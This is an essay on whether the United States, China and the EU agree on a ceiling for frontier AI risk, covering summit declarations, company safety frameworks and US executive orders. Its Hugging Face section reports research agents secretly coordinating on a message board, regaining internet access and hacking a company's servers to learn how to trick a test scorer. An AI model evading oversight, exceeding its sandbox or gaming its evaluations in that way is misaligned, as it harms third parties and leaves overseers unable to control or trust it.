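# Positions of the United States, China and the European Union on a shared ceiling for frontier AI risk

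## What a shared ceiling on frontier AI risk would be

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write software, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. A risk ceiling is a level of risk from these models that no developer may exceed, whatever form the limit takes. The ceiling is shared if several governments agree on it and each holds its own developers to it. By mid-October 2026, the United States, China and the European Union had not agreed on one, although governments and companies had discussed thresholds for severe or intolerable risk at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

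American and Chinese companies build the leading AI models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American models about seven months ahead. Companies in the EU build few such models, but the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on companies that build them.

Risk here means how likely a harm is combined with how bad it would be, as in engineering. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses this definition, as does most of the field. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic damage, and each law sets its own figures for that scale. One route to catastrophe is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Acceptance criteria are the stated conditions under which someone may judge a remaining risk low enough to proceed.

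Older industries have long had written criteria for acceptable risk. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, operators must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

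### Four forms a ceiling can take

The most direct form of ceiling is a limit on the probability of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. Such a limit applies directly to the harm people fear. It also puts cyberattacks and engineered pandemics on one scale, so a regulator is less likely to be strict about one and lax about the other.

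A numerical ceiling means little until the parties agree on what it covers. US rocket-launch rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast) and later allowed 100 in a million for all three together, which is roughly the same total. An AI ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per model would allow ten models a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000. Countries' existing risk limits also differ widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance is 1 in a million under one British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and 1 in 100 billion under a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations. The difference between these activities probably doesn't fully explain a gap of 100,000 times.

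A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model that triggers safeguards, notification or a halt, such as the ability to guide an untrained person towards making a biological weapon. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that AI companies mostly work this way, though some treat the threshold as a point at which to stop and others as one in a series of steps that bring stricter safeguards. Developers can test for a capability before release, but capability is only a proxy for risk, because the danger also depends on who gets access to the model and how well prepared everyone else is.

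Computing power is a cruder proxy. The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations pose extra danger, while Koessler and colleagues would use such counts only as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny. Finke considers a treaty that caps training compute. Inspectors could measure compute, but models would keep improving under the cap as algorithms and data got better.

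A red line rules out an outcome or behaviour altogether, whatever its probability. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition launched in September 2025 that asks governments for an agreement by the end of 2026, give the example of handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose first article bans artificial superintelligence, roughly AI far beyond human ability. Since nobody knows which step would produce it, the same article also bans activities that materially advance towards it. This second, earlier limit has to be based on something measurable. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that red lines on uses have a different weakness, because an authority can act on a forbidden use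 only once somebody has committed it.

The last form is a required procedure. The government requires the developer to assess its model, let outsiders test it, and justify the decision to go ahead, but doesn't specify a level of danger. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Chinese and Western scientists who meet as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), asks for a version of this in which developers "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". A procedure may not be a ceiling at all, since a company might complete every step and still release something dangerous. It seems fair to call it one only if the procedure can lead to a decision to stop and someone other than the developer can insist on that decision.

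In practice, ceilings combine these forms. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to state the probability of harm they would accept and use it to determine which capabilities would be too dangerous. They recommend that companies then base decisions mostly on tests for those capabilities, because the tests are more reliable than the probability estimates.

### One limit, two estimates

Suppose two governments, A and B, adopt the same probability limit, under which no AI model may create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people (all numbers here are invented). Both assess a company's finished model and agree that there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a capable group attempts such an attack with the model's help. They disagree about how often the company's safeguards would fail to stop the group and how often the attack would then succeed. A estimates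 1 in 100 for each, and B estimates 1 in 10.

| | Attempt in a year | Safeguards fail | Attack succeeds | Yearly chance | Verdict under a 1 in 10,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Permit |
| Government B | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Forbid |

Two tenfold disagreements, on matters where almost no data exist, multiply into a hundredfold difference between the two governments' risk estimates. Both apply the agreed limit in good faith, but one permits the model and the other forbids it. Changing the limit does not help much, because they still reach opposite decisions at any figure between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

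The obvious fix is for one body to make the estimate for everyone. Finke considers giving this job to a council of experts, but warns that a government might weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious overall, and would then see the council's estimate as a loss of sovereignty. Governments that foresee this are less likely to sign.

Another fix is to limit something that A and B would measure the same way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. If A and B ran the same agreed test of what the model can do, they would probably get similar scores. They would still have to negotiate which score is too high, and their old disagreement would return. But they would have it once, before either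 had a particular company's product to defend.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, would probably object to using numbers in the example at all. At a conference in Montreal in September 2026, he complained about people who announce a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. He said this was "not a mathematical result" and that it was misleading to present a "gut vibe check" as a measurement, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). A week earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Riehl (2026) reported in *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?*. Current and former employees had begun comparing their personal percentages. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers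 From Gary Marcus* made the same complaint about that exchange, saying that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities.

Gomez is right on the narrow point, and most people who favour limits agree with him. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable because there are few past incidents to learn from, so experts have to rely on judgment. They add that companies could exploit this to produce the low figure they want. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a false sense of precision and note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control.

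People estimate the probability of extinction from AI, even if they cannot measure it, because the stakes are too high to ignore. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) does not know how worried he ought to be, but he calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation.

The better reply to Gomez is that a limit does not need a number. A ban on AI control of nuclear launch contains no probability, and neither does a duty to halt when a model passes a given test. The EU's code of practice for these models also allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate". But whoever chooses the test or decides what "moderate" covers is still judging likelihood, only less visibly, and A and B could disagree about "moderate" just as they disagreed about 1 in 10,000. A company that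 releases a model has also accepted some level of risk, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The objection is therefore strong against a ceiling expressed as an extinction percentage but fairly weak against the other three forms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

These questions were fairly theoretical until the summer of 2026. In May and June OpenAI was training several research models for internal use. Many of the agents running on these models (agents are models that act on a computer over many steps) were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent left a note for the others in a shared software store on 12 May, and that an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the same store in early July did not understand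 what the agents had been doing there, so OpenAI repaired the store and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such missed signals.

The test was a set of 898 hacking problems called ExploitGym, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and regained internet access. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents on the board and 700 that joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July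 and admitted this the next day, calling it "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

At first OpenAI thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. In a separate case that summer, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. The EU's AI Office, which supervises providers of such models, has since sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

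The damage was far below any definition of catastrophe, and the episode is not enough to establish whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. But it does bear on where a ceiling would have to apply, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, and a limit that took effect at release would not have covered it. Most current limits also depend on the developer's word, and in this case OpenAI learned a week late what its agents had done.

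### Five questions for each government

To compare the American, Chinese and European positions, one can put the same questions to each.

1. Which harms count? Deaths and economic damage are the usual candidates, but a government may care as much about political stability or fundamental rights, which are hard to express as a threshold. Workshops held for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons. Governments might also agree on a limit while disagreeing about the harm it is for, and then fall out over when to relax it.

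2. Who decides what is acceptable? At present it is largely the companies. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice. A legislature or an international body could do it too.

3. What form does the limit take? After Hugging Face this has to include the stage at which it applies: training, internal testing or release. It also matters what a developer may compare its model with. If the rule is only "no more dangerous than what competitors already offer", every model can pass while the total danger climbs.

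4. Does it bind? A limit may carry penalties, or rest on a promise. Even a treaty usually has an exit. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

5. Who checks? The developer, an auditor it pays, a national agency and a rival government would not be equally believed. METR and Redwood had unusually good access to the agents' records, but at OpenAI's invitation and only for the days from 7 to 13 July.

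### What counts as evidence of a position

Governments answer these questions in documents and actions that deserve very different weight. Enforcement deserves the most, because it brings the government into conflict with a powerful company and sometimes with that company's home country. Larger enforcement steps deserve more weight than smaller ones. An order to withdraw a model, for example, would be a much larger step than a request for information.

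A law comes next, because it takes a majority to pass and another to repeal. But a government may not enforce it, so its text is better evidence of what the government can do than of what it will do. A US executive order binds federal agencies immediately, but any president can revoke it. The order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the next president revoked it in January 2025.

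Leaders' remarks are the weakest evidence of each side's position. In September 2026 Donald Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "Hoax", and in the same week Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that she would invite the main AI companies to discuss how to "pace the frontier", as CityNews reported. Neither remark changed a rule. Trump's probably deserves more weight, though, because a US president can issue an executive order alone, while the Commission needs the member states and the European Parliament to change a law.

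Joint declarations are harder to interpret. They rarely bind anyone, and negotiators tend to reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way, so a signature shows less about a government's position than it seems to. A refusal to sign, or a phrase dropped from one declaration to the next, can be more informative because some government had to insist on it.

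## Intolerable risk in the AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

The joint declarations most relevant to a shared ceiling come from four AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit produced a text for governments to endorse, none of them legally binding. The United States, China and the EU all endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but China did not endorse the Seoul statement and the United States did not endorse the Paris one.

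| Text | Severe harm | Thresholds | US | China | EU | Stated reason for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Could be "catastrophic" | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Weapons help and evasion of human oversight | A plan to identify them | Yes | No | Yes | China: none in the statement |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Only a general wish for "safe" AI | None | No | Yes | Yes | US: none at the time |
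| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Not mentioned | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the EU. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. This was substantial common ground for the United States and China. But the declaration never says that there is a level at which this risk becomes intolerable. It promises research, along with policies that each country will develop for itself, and uses the qualifiers "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times.

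Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed to a more specific text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). It describes two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. It is the only one of the four texts with a plan to identify thresholds for severe risk. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2024).

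The Paris statement was mostly about subjects other than intolerable risk. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 signatory countries and described a text about wider access to AI, the dangers of market concentration, and a new observatory for AI's energy use. China signed, as Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025) confirmed. The EU's member states had voted unanimously to endorse the statement on 6 February, five days before it came out, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Trump administration, three weeks in office, did not sign. Reuters reported that it gave no immediate reason, though Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit. Britain also refused, and a spokesperson for the prime minister said it would only sign initiatives "in the UK's national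 interest".

The text that the United States declined to sign was about energy and market concentration and did not propose a limit on catastrophic risk, so the refusal is only weak evidence that the United States opposes such a limit.

The official text of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (2026), whose 89 signatories include the United States, China and the EU, no longer mentions intolerable risk. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "threshold". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. One sentence seems to derive from the Bletchley declaration, in which governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. In New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" remains important.

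Washington or Beijing may have demanded this change as a condition of signing, but nobody struck out a stronger version during the summit. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft circulating in Brussels on 10 February, already had the final wording of that paragraph. India had also organised the meeting around seven themes, most of them about skills, access, energy and growth, and only one about whether AI can be trusted. A host with those priorities might well produce a text that omits catastrophic risk even if no guest objected to the subject.

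### What governments and companies promised in Seoul

The ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". This wording means that the threshold applies to a model as it would be without safeguards. A model that crosses it needs safeguards, but the statement does not rule out releasing the model once it has them. So the ministers were looking for a capability threshold, or something close to it, at which precautions should begin, but they did not promise to look for a point at which developers must stop.

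The ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals that governments could consider before the Paris summit. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), presented this as countries agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. That is accurate if it is read as an agreement to work on thresholds, not as agreement on the thresholds themselves.

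The companies promised more. On 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement, 16 of them signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full. Each company undertook to do the following before the Paris summit and afterwards:

- publish a safety framework that deals with severe risks
- set thresholds at which those risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and give examples of situations that would be intolerable
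- continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds
- "in the extreme", neither develop nor deploy the model if no safeguards can achieve that.

This is a ceiling, because it includes a duty to stop. The word "intolerable" appears in the companies' text but not in the ministers', although one would expect governments to say what a society will tolerate. The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. In practice each company does, and it should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The 16 companies could therefore all comply while setting different ceilings.

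The commitments also allow companies to define thresholds by capability, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and a company's choice can determine whether its model is over the threshold. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and its new model has that ability. The company filters dangerous questions and checks who its customers are, which reduces the danger to the public but does not change what the model can do. The model is still over the threshold if the threshold is a capability, but it may not be if the threshold is a level of risk. Under the risk reading, hardly any model is ever intolerable, provided the company trusts its own filters. Within weeks of the summit, Koessler and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds companies were adopting would keep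 risk at an acceptable level.

The two texts also cover different stages of a model's development and release. The ministers recognised a role for governments in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models. The companies' commitments extend to development, with risk assessments before and during training "as appropriate". OpenAI never meant to release the research models behind the Hugging Face break-in, so they would seem to fall under the companies' commitments but outside that part of the ministers' text.

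The ministers and the companies were also waiting for each other. The ministers planned to work out thresholds with the private sector, while the companies' thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements that their home governments had joined. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, had promised not to build a sufficiently dangerous model, but China had not joined the Seoul statement and so was not among the governments planning to define that level of danger.

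### What arrived by the Paris deadline

The governments do not appear to have produced any shared thresholds for Paris. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit did convene an expert discussion there, where people from the nuclear and aviation industries met others from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025), a post on the OECD's website, reports that some participants doubted AI could have numerical limits like aviation's, partly because the systems keep changing. Others answered that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. Participants also worried about how to convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold, which is the problem with the biological weapons example above.

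The post ends with open questions, including "What actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed?" Leaving these open is reasonable for a research field, but the post is far from a proposal that ministers could adopt.

The companies did better, though unevenly. According to a version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* from soon after the summit, ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, although xAI's was only a draft. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu had not. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counted neither as the kind of framework the companies had committed to publish.

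The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, concluded nine days after the summit opened that most of the 16 companies had not fully met their pledges. It named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them.

Two more Chinese companies joined late. The British government updated its list of signatories on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported new Chinese names on it, including MiniMax. METR's list also includes 01.AI. Neither company had published a framework when METR compiled its list, but they had signed up only three days before the summit began, while Zhipu had had almost nine months, so the lack of a framework is weak evidence of their intentions.

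In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments outside the summits, under a state-backed industry alliance, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes. The pledges quoted in the paper cover safety assessments before release and testing throughout a model's life. They overlap with the Seoul commitments but do not give a level of risk at which a company would stop. The nearest Chinese counterpart to what the Seoul commitments called for is a July 2025 framework from the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. Its red lines can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release.

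### Was there a consensus to lose?

The table of signatories suggests that the three powers reached a consensus in 2023 and then lost it, which is partly right. At Bletchley all three accepted in writing that AI could cause catastrophic harm, but the text that all three endorsed in 2026 contained no such statement.

But the split over anything more specific goes back to Bletchley. On the second day of that summit, a smaller group of governments and companies backed a separate statement on safety testing. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) lists the United States and the EU but not China. It is unclear from the statement whether China declined or Britain never asked. In Seoul, China was missing from both the ministers' text and the leaders' declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). So the United States, China and the EU have never jointly endorsed a summit text that contains a threshold, or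 even a plan to find one. The United States shared the plan that faded after Seoul with the EU and 26 other countries.

Governments have to agree on a danger before they can agree on a limit, and the three had arguably taken that first step at Bletchley. The later texts leave out severe harm but don't contradict what Bletchley said about it, so I don't think a real consensus broke down. Less seems to have been lost than that story suggests, and the three had agreed on less to begin with.

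### Were the promises too vague to matter?

The charge of vagueness holds for the governments' promises because they would be hard to break. It is hard to think of anything short of ignoring AI safety completely that would break the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul ministers set themselves an ambition rather than a deadline, so they could say they had kept their word as long as they had tried.

The argument about vagueness is less convincing for the companies. They had promised a specific document by a specific date, so METR and the Midas Project could identify which of them had failed to deliver. Those companies faced no consequences because the commitments contain no penalties, which is a separate weakness.

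The contents of the companies' documents are much harder to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often so vague that an outsider could not tell whether a company had kept them. Yet the Seoul text says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. A METR review of 12 policies found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

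Anterola and colleagues also compare what three companies say about cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well defended targets. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". The two thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic put off defining a cyber threshold in an earlier policy and dropped the category in February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, although it still tests for cyber abilities. The pledge allows all three positions, so it gives little help to a company that wants to be stricter than its competitors.

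Still, companies have acted on their thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. These announcements would make little sense without published thresholds, but they don't show that any company held back a model it would otherwise have released.

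The frameworks have also acquired some legal force. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and the EU's code of practice has a similar provision for its signatories. It is easier to require a document that most of the industry already writes, and at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by then, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Legislators did not need the summits to think of the requirement, however. China has not made such frameworks compulsory, though Zhang and colleagues recommend that it should.

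## Innovation and leadership in the US view of acceptable risk

The United States endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts under President Joe Biden and the New Delhi declaration under Donald Trump. Neither president set a maximum level of risk for American AI companies. Their policies differ mainly on how much companies must tell the government and on whether an unsafe model or a slower industry is the bigger worry.

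### Biden's reporting duty

Two days before the Bletchley summit, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Its strictest provisions applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The Seoul ministers later described severe risk in much the same way.

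The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, at least until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could help with biological weapons or copy itself.

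A company with alarming results had to report them, but the duty did not stop it from releasing the model. The reporting duty was therefore not a ceiling, though officials could have used the reports to set one. The order also committed the United States to promoting safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", which probably meant China.

The government did its own testing through the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not cover other frontier companies or make the results public.

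### What Trump removed and what he kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order does not use the word "risk". It required officials to identify actions agencies had taken under Biden's order that might obstruct this policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them.

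Vice President JD Vance took the same position at the Paris summit in February, telling the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. In June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), published that July, suggests that the government was still interested in dangerous models, despite the new name and the speech. It begins by describing a "race to achieve global dominance" and criticises Biden's order for foreshadowing "an onerous regulatory regime". But the same chapter, in AGORA's copy, also says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a military research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on methods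 of controlling AI systems.

The plan's last chapter calls for the government to be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models. CAISI would lead this work in partnership with developers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to begin with the biological risks that could cause a pandemic. For cyber risk, the plan proposes a centre for operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats.

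On biosecurity, the plan is stricter with laboratories than with AI companies. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and the plan would enforce this rather than rely on promises. Intervening here is sensible because someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs the material. But the plan lets AI developers decide how dangerous the instructions their models provide may be.

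The plan still covers most of the dangers in Biden's definition but does not include the duty to report on them. CAISI could test a model if the developer agreed. The plan suggests that regulators might over time use such evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, but it does not propose a new limit.

### Voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

The administration began to act after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 5 May the administration said that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to the accounting firm EY. Trump was due to sign an order on such reviews on 21 May, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites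 vetting of top AI models*. He signed a version of the order on 2 June.

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, receive it. The order bars the use of these provisions to create any mandatory licence or preclearance.

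Biden's order made reporting compulsory and covered biological weapons and loss of control, while Trump's review is voluntary and concerns hacking. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* therefore overstates the similarity when it calls this a full circle. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes whether a system acts on human values, to AI security. Trump's order also directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It is unclear whether this would help with agents that break in on their own initiative, as OpenAI's did less than six weeks later.

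The order creates the federal government's first capability threshold, but crossing it only makes a model eligible for early review. The tests behind the threshold are secret, so other governments can hardly adopt it.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took a much less voluntary step by directing Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a more restricted version released that week. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributed the directive to the Commerce Department, whose officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's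 *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt essentially all new releases. A Pentagon official, Kirsten Davies, replied that "some things are simply more important than revenue cycles", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days before the directive, Anthropic had asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

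| Measure | Dangers it covers | What triggers it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evading human control | 10^26 training operations | Must report plans, security and test results |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Cyberattacks | Score on classified tests | May offer up to 30 days' access |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Apparently cyber misuse | Reported way around safeguards | Must cut off foreign nationals |
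| White House Accord, September 2026 | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Developing or deploying frontier models | Promises controls and audits |

It is unclear how much the directive reveals about acceptable risk, because it may have been partly a punishment. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the treatment of OpenAI suggests that punishment was not the only motive. On 26 June OpenAI restricted its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites both cases as evidence that "voluntary" review had become licensing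 in practice.

The Center is a progressive think tank critical of this administration, but its point is reasonable, because a company that has watched a competitor lose a product overnight will not treat the next request as optional. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to the secrecy, since the administration reportedly finalised the review framework in early August and declined to publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for the framework's release so that Congress could use it in drafting rules for frontier AI.

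The two interventions in one summer show that the administration considers some models too dangerous to release in the way their developers intended, but they are little evidence of a system. Without published criteria, developers cannot work out in advance which models those are, and a later president could change the threshold without telling anyone.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

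The one-page Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members oversees the other three layers and receives the reports.

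None of these layers sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. In that respect the Accord is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul, where they agreed to set thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop a model at all. The Accord is more specific about who checks, and its clause on unintended hacking covers something close to the Hugging Face break-in. But the company chooses its own controls, and the auditor assesses whether they work as intended, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

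Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name members or explain how it would work. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief fits the emphasis on security, but the appointment does not set a limit on the risk developers may take.

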